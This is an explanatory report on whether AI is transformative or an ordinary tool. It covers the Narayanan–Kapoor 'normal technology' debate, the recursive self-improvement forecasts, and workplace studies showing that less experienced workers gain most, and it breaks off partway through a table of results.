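# Is AI transformative or just another tool, and does the answer depend on the user's expertise?

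## What does it mean to call AI transformative, or just another tool?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad term for computer systems that do work otherwise requiring human thought, such as writing, translating, programming or reading a medical scan. Most of the current argument is about large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and respond to requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, the best known product built on them, appeared in November 2022. People who use the same systems, sometimes in the same office, have since come to disagree about them. Some regard AI as a break with all earlier technology, while others see it as useful software like the spreadsheet or the search engine. Both groups may be describing their own experience correctly, and the benefit may depend on what the user already knows.

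Testing that explanation requires separating two questions that the dispute usually combines. The first is how much AI will change work, wealth and daily life. The second is whether AI is something people use, as they use a machine, or a new kind of thing that the history of machines does not cover.

### Size and kind

Economists call a technology with very wide effects a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined the term in the 1990s by three criteria. The technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving and so keeps getting cheaper for its users, and makes new products and processes easier to invent. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) applied these criteria to electricity and information technology. Electricity spread more widely, but information technology improved more and did more to spur invention, and its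 price fell at least a hundred times faster. Jovanovic and Rousseau also point out that most technologies meet each criterion to some degree, so a general-purpose technology differs from the rest only in how fully it meets them. Calling AI a general-purpose technology is therefore a claim about its reach, and it leaves open whether AI differs in kind from other tools.

"Transformative AI" is a much stronger term. It usually means AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, a definition that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has used since 2016. The organisation found that most people who encountered this definition took it to mean something smaller, so it charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart,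 including those from the Black Death and both world wars. The definition also allows for delayed effects. By 1810 the full industrial revolution may already have been inevitable, although most of its effects were still to come, so a lack of visible upheaval today is only weak evidence against transformative AI.

Many people who say "transformative" don't mean change on that scale. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found that people used the word for everything from changes in banking to a new epoch of civilisation, and proposed three levels. All three involve change that is irreversible in practice. At the lowest level, the change stays mostly within one domain, as when nuclear weapons altered warfare. At the middle level, it reaches most important parts of life, and their examples are electricity and the internal combustion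 engine. Only the highest level, "radically transformative", matches the agricultural and industrial revolutions and therefore Open Philanthropy's definition.

A technology can be both transformative and just a tool, and electricity is the most instructive example. Few people would call it anything other than a tool, since it has no aims and powers whatever people connect to it. Yet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that trying to do without it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Its early users did not necessarily see much of this transformation. According to Jovanovic and Rousseau, textile firms in New England around 1900 replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and went on driving the same shafts and looms. For those mills, electricity was just another tool. Productivity across the economy began to rise only after 1915, as central power grids and machines with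 their own motors spread.

People can therefore agree that AI will have large effects and still disagree about what kind of technology it is. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and reject the view of it as a separate species. They do not mean that its effects will be minor, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. *AI 2027*, written by their best-known opponents, forecasts that AI will take over AI research and soon surpass people. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, the two groups agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet. They disagree about whether it will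 continue to behave like earlier technologies after that.

Critics of the word "tool" reject it for different reasons. Some expect AI to design its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but never turned themselves into something else. This is mainly a claim about the future. Engen (2026), in *Slutt å kalle KI et verktøy* ("Stop calling AI a tool"), objects to the present use of the word. He argues that a tool behaves predictably and helps someone practise a craft, as the guitar helps the guitarist and the ultrasound machine helps the midwife. Predictability seems a shaky test, since it comes in degrees. But if a tool is whatever extends someone's skill, the same AI system could be a tool for an illustrator who uses it to try out compositions and something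 else for a customer who orders a finished picture from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the question of AI's place in society from whether an individual user does better to think of a given system as a tool or as, say, an intern. Someone who calls AI transformative after a week at work is usually describing that week. Their account can be accurate but still be weak evidence about the economy, and it may not hold for a colleague.

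### Assistants and agents

Much also depends on what the user asks the system to do. An assistant answers or makes suggestions, while the person carries out the work. If a traveller asks for the best way to get to Paris on Friday, the assistant lists flights, and the traveller compares them and buys the ticket. An agent takes a series of actions itself to reach a goal. If the traveller tells it to book a flight to Paris for under 200 euros, it opens the airline's website, chooses a flight, fills in the form and pays.

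Formal definitions take the same approach. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their surroundings with a degree of autonomy to achieve specific goals. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test to decide which products to catalogue. A system had to work through most of a task with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, handle vague instructions, and change things in the world as well as talk about them. In practice, the index checked whether a system had permission to alter files or data on a computer and could use other software at least three times without step-by-step guidance. Thirty products qualified at the end of 2025.

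Whether an AI system is an assistant or an agent is partly a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), a framework, grades agents by the role left to the user, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches. It mainly argues that developers can change this role without changing how capable the model is. The same model can therefore be an assistant in one product and an agent in another. Most agents still leave the user something to do, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, found no fully autonomous agents in operation.

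The AI systems of late 2026 can do a great deal in either role, though unevenly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that progress is fast and increasingly hard to measure. Progress is clearest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The models are weaker on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar pattern among the company's own agents. According to Udinmwen's summary of the figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents complete 46% of research tasks that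 would take a person two to four hours. They succeed in 79% of checks on the training of new models, but fail in 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

Ordinary office work is a different sort of test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. The six included the two strongest models on Epoch AI's own index, but none met the standard that the group expects of an employee. A system that misses this high bar may still save an employee hours, as long as the employee can tell which parts of its work to keep.

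### What counts as expertise

"Expert" is no clearer than "transformative", because researchers who compare beginners with experts do not all define the two groups in the same way.

Years in the job are the easiest measure of expertise to obtain, but long service is not the same as high skill. Performance before AI is a closer measure of skill. Researchers count how many cases a worker closed per hour in the months before the system arrived, or they set everyone a first task without AI and mark it. Others use education, and compare people with and without a degree in the subject. Task expertise is narrower than any of these, and means command of the particular task, whatever the person's title or record. The last kind of expertise is skill with AI itself, which includes knowing how to phrase a request, which jobs to hand over and when to distrust a fluent answer.

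The same person can be an expert by one of these measures and a beginner by another. Take a lawyer with twenty years in property law who has to answer a question about patents. She is an expert by service and education, but she may have less task expertise than a second-year patent office clerk, and a student who works with AI every day may use the system better than either of them. If AI helps her a great deal, one study could correctly count the result as a gain for experts and another could correctly count it as a gain for beginners.

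### How to measure who gains

The most reliable evidence on whether AI helps comes from randomized trials, which assign AI to people or tasks by chance. Without random assignment, comparing users with non-users can easily mislead, because people who choose to take up a new system may already be keener or quicker. Random assignment spreads such differences evenly, at least in large groups. It also accounts for temporary swings in performance. Some of the workers with the worst results in March merely had a bad month and will improve in April with or without AI. The comparison group improves for the same reason, so the difference between the groups excludes that effect.

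However, trials randomly assign access to AI but not expertise, which limits what they can establish about the role of expertise. A good trial can establish that AI raised output by different amounts for experienced and new staff. It can't establish as firmly that experience caused the difference, because experienced staff may also be older, better paid or in charge of harder cases.

Trials measure success in different units, such as exam marks, lines of code or customer ratings. To compare them, researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SD). A standard deviation measures how spread out a set of scores is. Suppose the scores on a test average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. If they follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of people score between 50 and 70. A gain of 0.3 SD is 3 points, which would move a person from the middle of the group to above roughly 62% of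 it. The size of a standard deviation depends on the group, though. Among people of very similar ability, it might be only 5 points, and the same 3-point gain would count as 0.6 SD.

Even in a perfect trial, the answer to "who gains most?" can depend on how the gain is calculated. For example, a beginner and an expert might each write reports of equal quality for an eight-hour day, first without AI and then with it.

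| | Beginner | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per day without AI | 4 | 10 |
| Reports per day with AI | 6 | 13 |
| Gain in reports per day | 2 | 3 |
| Gain in per cent | 50% | 30% |
| Minutes saved on each report | 40 | 11 |

The beginner's output grows by a larger percentage (50% against 30%), but the expert gains more reports (three against two). Measured in minutes saved per report, the beginner gains more, because each report took the beginner longer to begin with. Whether the gap between them widens or narrows also depends on the measure. It grows from six reports a day to seven, while the beginner's output rises from 40% of the expert's to 46%.

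Anyone making a claim about who gains most must therefore state how they measure the gain, and the right measure depends on the purpose. A manager with one AI licence to assign would get more reports by giving it to the expert. For a beginner who is paid by the report and wants to know how much the system will raise his income, the percentage is more useful.

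## What are the arguments that AI is an ordinary technology, and that it is not?

The best-known argument that AI is a technology like earlier ones is an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. It has drawn criticism ever since. Narayanan and Kapoor have answered some of their critics, tested parts of their argument and, in November 2026, helped found a research organisation to pursue it.

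### What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "normal"

Narayanan and Kapoor intend "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool and say it is a mistake to think of it as a humanlike intelligence. They predict that its large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive. And they recommend that people treat AI as something they can and should control, which they think is possible without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

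Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their September 2025 guide that their economic and safety arguments rest on different reasons. A reader could therefore agree that AI will spread slowly and still worry about losing control of it.

The guide also corrects the common misreading that the essay predicted a stall in AI progress. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because they had never made that prediction. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep growing fast, so they don't regard a disappointing model as evidence for their view, or a brilliant one as evidence against it.

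They also do not consider themselves sceptics. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) described AI as a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution. That meets even Open Philanthropy's strict definition of transformative AI. The dispute is therefore more about how fast the change will come and who will be in charge of it than about whether AI will bring great change.

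### From a new model to a changed economy

The prediction of slow change depends on a sequence in which researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, early users work out what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, and the obstacles come from the essay and the guide.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
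|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Limited computing power, and researchers who crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Faults that appear only in real use, and know-how that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Individuals who create simple apps with AI | Time to learn the uses and risks, and to change habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Slow reform of organisations, jobs and laws |

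Products take longest to develop where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any person. Developers of self-driving cars rely on a similar loop, in which a better system can drive in more realistic conditions and so collects better data. But unlike a lost game, a crash can kill, so the developers had to keep each round small, and the process took more than two decades. Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, separates two causes of this delay in her debate with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Developers have to wait for data from real use, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system still has faults.

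Office work is less dangerous, but much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down. An AI product may have to learn it separately in each company, and companies may refuse to share their data. New medical treatments also require trials on people, which, according to Narayanan, often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of participants.

Anyone can get a good product the day it is released, but people still need time to change how they work. Institutions can put off changing for far longer. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, at enormous cost.

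### How factories took up electricity

The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute uses the electrification of factories as its main historical example. It draws on the economic historian Paul David, who found that the benefits took decades to arrive. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

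Much of the delay came from the layout of steam-powered factories. One engine turned a long central shaft, and belts carried the motion to the machines, so every machine had to stand within reach of the shaft and run at the pace it set. This is why the New England textile mills gained little when they replaced only the engine.

Protocolized's *Durable AI Adoption*, which follows Warren Devine's history of the change, dates the next step to another quarter of a century later, when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then run the machines independently and place them in the order the work moved along the production line. The large gains came from this new layout, which also required owners to reorganise the work, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained them. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so each industry had to find it by experiment.

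An office can make the same mistake as the mills. Suppose an insurer uses AI to draft letters in one minute instead of thirty, but each letter still waits three days for a manager's signature. The clerk saves almost half an hour per letter, but the customer waits about as long as before. To gain more, the insurer would have to decide which letters need a signature, and that decision involves questions of liability and trust that a better model does not settle.

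The comparison with electricity has limits. Electrification required wires, motors and often new buildings, whereas a new AI model reaches existing phones and computers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and think it has probably made adoption slightly faster. Unlike an electric motor, AI can also help with the reorganisation itself, by studying a company's procedures and writing software to connect its departments. We cannot estimate how much time that will save from the history of electricity.

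### Why test scores can mislead

GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. This seems to contradict the prediction of slow change, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models recall well, and barely tests the skills of legal practice. Tests tend to leave out the tasks that matter most because those tasks are harder to mark. For example, automating the preparation of legal filings would change the profession far more than automating the sorting of legal requests by field. But sorting has a correct answer, while good lawyers disagree about the strategy for a filing.

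Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, can also understate what AI achieves in use, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of an agent that fails only because a website asks it to prove it is human. The newsletter recommends adding long, messy tests in realistic settings. In one such test, agents built a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer) that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. In another, an AI system ran a small shop in an office.

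The essay's estimate of AI's usefulness is out of date in one field, software engineering. In April 2025 its authors thought that AI's impact on real-world software engineering was modest. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that programmers had been especially quick to adopt agents, and that agents had greatly reduced the work of coding and debugging. But he estimated that these tasks had been only about a third of the job. People still have to find out what customers need and understand the finished program well enough to take responsibility for it.

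### Why they expect people to stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument about control by distinguishing intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Likewise, an AI system could be very capable without being powerful if people do not give it the means to act.

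Much research on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, assumes such systems will become powerful and tries to ensure that they act in people's interests, a goal called alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI systems from acquiring that much power. They recommend methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as auditing a system before release, monitoring it in operation, giving it only the permissions it needs, making its actions reversible, and installing automatic cut-offs. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person either stops reading what they approve or loses out to a faster, less careful competitor.

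They also expect these methods to change jobs, so that more and more human work consists of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. Narayanan compares the future office worker to a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the lifting.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies will take the trouble to control AI because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Their best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. This is thin evidence for other industries, because a car crash is easy to trace to the company responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media as an industry where the harm was hard to trace and market pressure did not produce safety. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.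 Their claim that people will keep control is therefore partly a hope about policy. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan said it would take laws and hard political work to keep companies from handing their management to AI.

### The case for a break with the past

Their opponents doubt that the history of machines is any guide to AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that a class of technology that "has never existed before" could arrive within two years. He expects greater change than anyone has experienced in their lifetime, and thinks slowing down would probably be good if the whole world could do so together.

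theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, a post by a pseudonymous blogger, boils the dispute down to whether AI can keep acquiring abilities until it covers everything a person can do. If it can, it will also be able to do the supervising that Narayanan and Kapoor reserve for people. theahura has yet to hear why any human task should be out of reach. A company that wants to automate a job can pay people to record themselves doing it, and then use the recordings to train the next model.

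Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once automation makes a task cheap, people move on to work that is not yet automated, including work that does not exist today. They also argue that AI makes people more capable, so AI alone should be compared with people who use AI. Neither reply holds if the person has nothing to add. They concede that this has already happened in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they believe that few important tasks are like chess.

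In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that others could check. They said AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the limit has little to do with biology, because much of what decides an election is chance, and they think a trained team with simple software can already predict most of the rest. An AI system that clearly and repeatedly beat such teams would refute them on this point. theahura's argument is harder to test this way, because even if no task is out of reach forever, it doesn't follow that AI will master them all soon.

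Another objection is that AI agents may not need years of real-world practice in each industry to gain new abilities, a requirement that would make progress slow. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading of the essay, argues that an AI system that becomes superhuman at programming may pick up general skills on the way, such as planning and managing its own work. It could then advance quickly in other fields without much feedback from them.

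Two agents that each succeed 70% of the time can differ in how useful they are. If one always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can give it those tasks and keep the rest. The other may fail at random on 30% of attempts at any task, which makes it of little use without supervision. The benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined would give both agents the same score. When the team measured consistency and related qualities separately, it found that reliability had risen by only five to ten percentage points over roughly two years, while accuracy had risen sharply.

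Narayanan derives a rule of thumb from this. As of mid-2026, an agent can be general-purpose, work without supervision or handle high-stakes tasks, but it can have only two of these properties at once. Someone might leave a general-purpose agent alone to sort holiday photographs, but not to pay a company's suppliers. He hopes that reliability will keep improving.

### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

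People who argue that AI is not an ordinary technology often point to how quickly people adopted it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had adopted generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, compared with only 20% for personal computers after three years.

The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute disputes what these figures mean. A personal computer was a large purchase, while anyone can try a chatbot for free, and the figures don't measure how many hours people spend using either. Adjusted for how much people use each, AI may have spread more slowly than personal computers did.

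In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between making a technology available and getting people to use it well. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but this included dictation software. In 2024, 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

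But the thinking models also provide evidence against them. Use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose automatically between quick and slow answers. The obstacle was the product's design, and one update removed much of it. Design obstacles may be removed much faster than those that depend on training, law or trust.

Each side also has a theory about why the other is mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI adoption feels faster than it is because people must decide whether to take up each new use as soon as they hear of it. They had years to get used to the idea of the internet, because early access was expensive and slow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Both theories may be right, but neither is evidence about how fast AI is spreading.

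A historian's view in late 2026 was closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a talk to fellow historians, says people are taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable.

### AI that helps to build better AI

*AI 2027* predicts a sudden break, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which each advance in AI could speed up the next. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, expects superintelligence by 2030 for similar reasons.

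Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the biggest obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Even if an AI system improved its own design, progress would still depend on clinical trials, regulators and companies reorganising. They also doubt that AI can speed up every part of AI research, citing Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest does not change, the work as a whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. The table shows the result for *s* = 100.

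| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

If AI speeds up half of the work, the total time falls by at most half, because the other half takes as long as before. The total speedup becomes dramatic only when AI can speed up almost all of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor think some work will probably remain that AI cannot speed up, while theahura expects that remainder to disappear. This arithmetic doesn't show who is right, but it explains how people who agree about what AI can do today can expect such different futures.

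AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a mid-2026 attempt by a team led from Princeton University to find part of this remainder. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of AI use and computing power to answer them. The same researchers reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both. Some of the agents' ideas impressed them, but the agents dropped those ideas early after trying them on poor data, and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The team also acknowledges that its leaders are known for one position in the debate. It plans to repeat the test with newer models.

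### What would change their minds?

In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In July 2026, Narayanan repeated that the framework holds unless there is a break of this kind. But he also showed how vague the condition is. "Self-improvement" could mean anything from an AI system trying many small changes to its design and keeping those that work, which software has done for years, to AI replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the company's shorter research tasks, so whether the condition has been met in 2026 depends on how much self-improvement it requires.

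Narayanan and Kapoor have given AI self-improvement more weight over time. In 2025 they explained that they said little about it because it would not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The first item on STABL's research agenda is how to measure progress towards self-improvement.

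The same announcement presents obstacles as problems to work on. People who expect superintelligence to cure most diseases quickly tend to ignore clinical trials, and their opponents often mention the trials without going further. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan ask whether trials could be made faster. If so, the pace of change depends partly on political choices, and history is a less certain guide to it. They also criticise people who want to protect existing professions and institutions from AI for its own sake. Such critics, in turn, object to the word "normal". Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series of critical perspectives on AI in education, treats the word as rhetoric and rejects it.

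Another possible test is how quickly people adopt AI for high-stakes work. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no example of rapid adoption in such work, even where regulation was not an obstacle, and they called the adoption rate a key figure to watch. Programming now comes closest to an exception, but computers can check much of that work, so it may not be a good guide to medicine or law.

On the other side, Daniel Kokotajlo, a lead author of *AI 2027*, still expected superintelligence in 2027 as of late November 2026, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He put the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Ege Erdil, who debated him, put it at about 20%, and his middle estimate for full automation is 2040. When the *AI 2027* group asked Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like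 2025. One of these expectations for 2027 will look badly wrong within about a year, although AI could still surpass every human expert before 2029, as Kokotajlo thinks is more likely than not.

His record offers some support to both sides, because he foresaw what AI would be able to do better than how people would use it. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in his 2021 forecast of the next five years "eerily accurate", but add that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded.

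### Averages and individual users

All of these arguments concern AI's effect on whole societies, so even if one side were completely right, a particular accountant or nurse could not learn from them what to expect. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI generally brings modest benefits when researchers test it with professionals in realistic settings, but an average can hide large differences between people. If ten people start using AI and their output rises by 10% on average, all ten may have gained 10%, or five may have gained 30% while the other five lost 10%.

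A reader called Jim asked Patel whether he had "a real job" in which he used AI every day. Jim had one, and his experience there was nothing like what Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agreed that today's models lack basic abilities to learn and are less productive as a result, but he kept his forecast. Their views are compatible, because Jim was describing one job in 2026 and Patel was predicting the world of 2030. Someone in the same job with more or less expertise than Jim might have given Patel a different report.

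## Why have many workplace studies found that beginners gain most?

In late 2020, before ChatGPT was released, a large American software company began giving its customer support staff an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. New and weaker workers improved a great deal, while the best hardly improved. Later experiments found similar results among writers, programmers and people without a degree. This narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger workers is called levelling, and it has several possible causes.

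### A call centre that introduced AI in stages

The company sells business software to small American firms, whose owners contact its support staff by text chat. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) analysed three million of these chats by 5,172 workers, most of them in the Philippines. A chat takes about 40 minutes, and workers spend most of that time finding out what is wrong. The AI assistant used the conversation to suggest replies and links to technical documents. Only the worker saw the suggestions, and could send, edit or ignore them.

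Workers got the assistant at different times, mostly because of practical limits. Two trainers ran all the introductory sessions alongside their other duties, and managers spread each team across several sessions to keep the service running. The researchers could therefore compare the change in a worker's output after getting the assistant with the change over the same months among colleagues without it.

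This method is weaker than a randomized trial because managers chose who got AI first. The workers they chose already resolved 2.0 problems an hour, against 1.7 for those who never got access. Comparing changes removes a constant difference like this, but it would not help if the chosen workers were also improving faster. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis using the date AI first reached a worker's team instead of the date the worker got access. The estimated gain was larger, so the managers' choices probably did not inflate the original result.

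On average, AI raised the number of problems that a worker resolved per hour by 15%. (The often-quoted 14% comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2023 working paper.) The researchers ranked workers by their earlier speed, success rate and customer ratings, and divided them into fifths. Workers in the lowest fifth resolved 0.5 more problems an hour, a gain of 36%. Those in the highest fifth showed no significant change in output, and their success rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Weaker workers therefore gained more whether the gain is measured in problems resolved or in per cent.

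Time in the job also mattered. Workers in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems an hour with AI, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. The researchers adjusted the results by skill for time in the job, and the results by time in the job for skill, so low skill and inexperience each seem to have increased the benefit.

New workers solved about 1.8 problems an hour at first. They took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 without AI, and two months when they had AI from the start.

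### How an assistant can pass on experience

Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the assistant gave weaker workers the habits of the best ones. Its developers trained it on past chats and their outcomes, giving extra weight to the chats of top performers. Those workers tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution, which takes longer at first but avoids solving the wrong problem. Few of them could write down exact rules for when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer, but their chats contain thousands of examples. New workers try out these habits when they follow the assistant's suggestions, while top performers mostly get suggestions to do what they already do.

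The wording of the chats fits this account. Among workers with AI, the similarity between strong and weak workers' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weaker workers changed their writing more. The researchers consider this only suggestive, because the topics of the chats may also have changed.

The kinds of problems AI helped with are more telling. Even a new worker knows how to reset a password, so the assistant can add little there. It shortened chats about the most common topics by roughly 10% and those about moderately rare topics by 14%. The researchers then controlled for how common each topic was overall and compared topics each worker had handled often with topics that worker had rarely seen. AI saved 15% of the time on the least familiar topics and 10% on the most familiar. The assistant had similar amounts of training material in both cases, so the difference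 probably comes from the worker's own task expertise.

Technical failures sometimes stopped the AI assistant from working for a few minutes or hours. During these outages, workers still finished chats 15–25% faster than before they had the assistant, which suggests they had learned from it rather than just passing on its replies. The gain was small one month after they got the assistant and larger after three months. It appeared among workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

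Some workers therefore seem to have learned from the assistant, though outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise. The saving was even larger during outages than the 10–15% when the assistant worked, which suggests that the chats in those hours were unusual. People who follow advice closely may also learn quickly anyway.

The mechanism creates a long-term problem for the company. Top performers followed more of the suggestions over time, even though the quality of their work had declined slightly. If they stop working out their own solutions, later versions of the assistant will have fewer good examples to learn from.

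### Writers and programmers

*Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) tested ChatGPT, then two months old and running on GPT-3.5, on 453 professionals with degrees, including marketers, managers and grant writers. Each wrote two pieces typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first piece, some participants, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT for the second. Other professionals from the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used it.

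People with ChatGPT finished in about 16 minutes instead of 27, and their grades were 0.45 standard deviations higher. Those with a low grade on the first piece gained one to two points on the second, while those with a high first grade kept it. Both groups saved about ten minutes, so AI narrowed the gap in quality without saving weaker writers more time.

The third of these early studies, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), analysed three randomized trials of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In 2022 and 2023, Copilot mainly suggested the next lines of code as the programmer typed. The researchers counted pull requests, the batches of code that programmers submit for others to review.

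| Company | Period | Programmers | Gain in pull requests among users | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | 27% | 13 |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 320 | 18% | 19 |
| An electronics manufacturer | September to October 2023 | 3,054 | 54% | 43 |
| Combined | | | 26% | 10 |

The standard error measures how far chance may have moved a result. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so the combined gain could be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Accenture also ran a second experiment but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. Including that experiment lowers the combined gain to 21%.

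Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. Recent hires, junior staff and programmers who had previously produced less all seemed to benefit more, but Cui and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because the results vary so much from week to week. Recent hires also aren't necessarily beginners, since someone new to Microsoft may have programmed elsewhere for many years.

These three studies are best read as evidence about earlier AI tools and how people used them. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and the early Copilot could do far less than the assistants of late 2026, and programmers now often hand whole tasks to agents.

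### Does the pattern hold in newer experiments?

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran a randomized trial in its customer service in January and February 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 workers with less than a year in the job. Alibaba randomly gave about half of them an assistant based on Qwen, its family of language models. The assistant drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution at the start of the chat. These chats lasted under eight minutes on average, and a worker usually handled two or three at once.

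Workers with access identified the problem 8% faster, but the whole chat became only 1% shorter. Average customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a 5-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change, perhaps because company rules still limited which solutions workers could offer.

The averages again combine very different results. The table divides workers into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment.

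| Earlier ratings | Share of chats in which workers used AI | Effect of access on ratings | Effect of access on chat length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | +0.81 | −5.9% |
| Second fifth | 25% | +0.19 | No clear effect |
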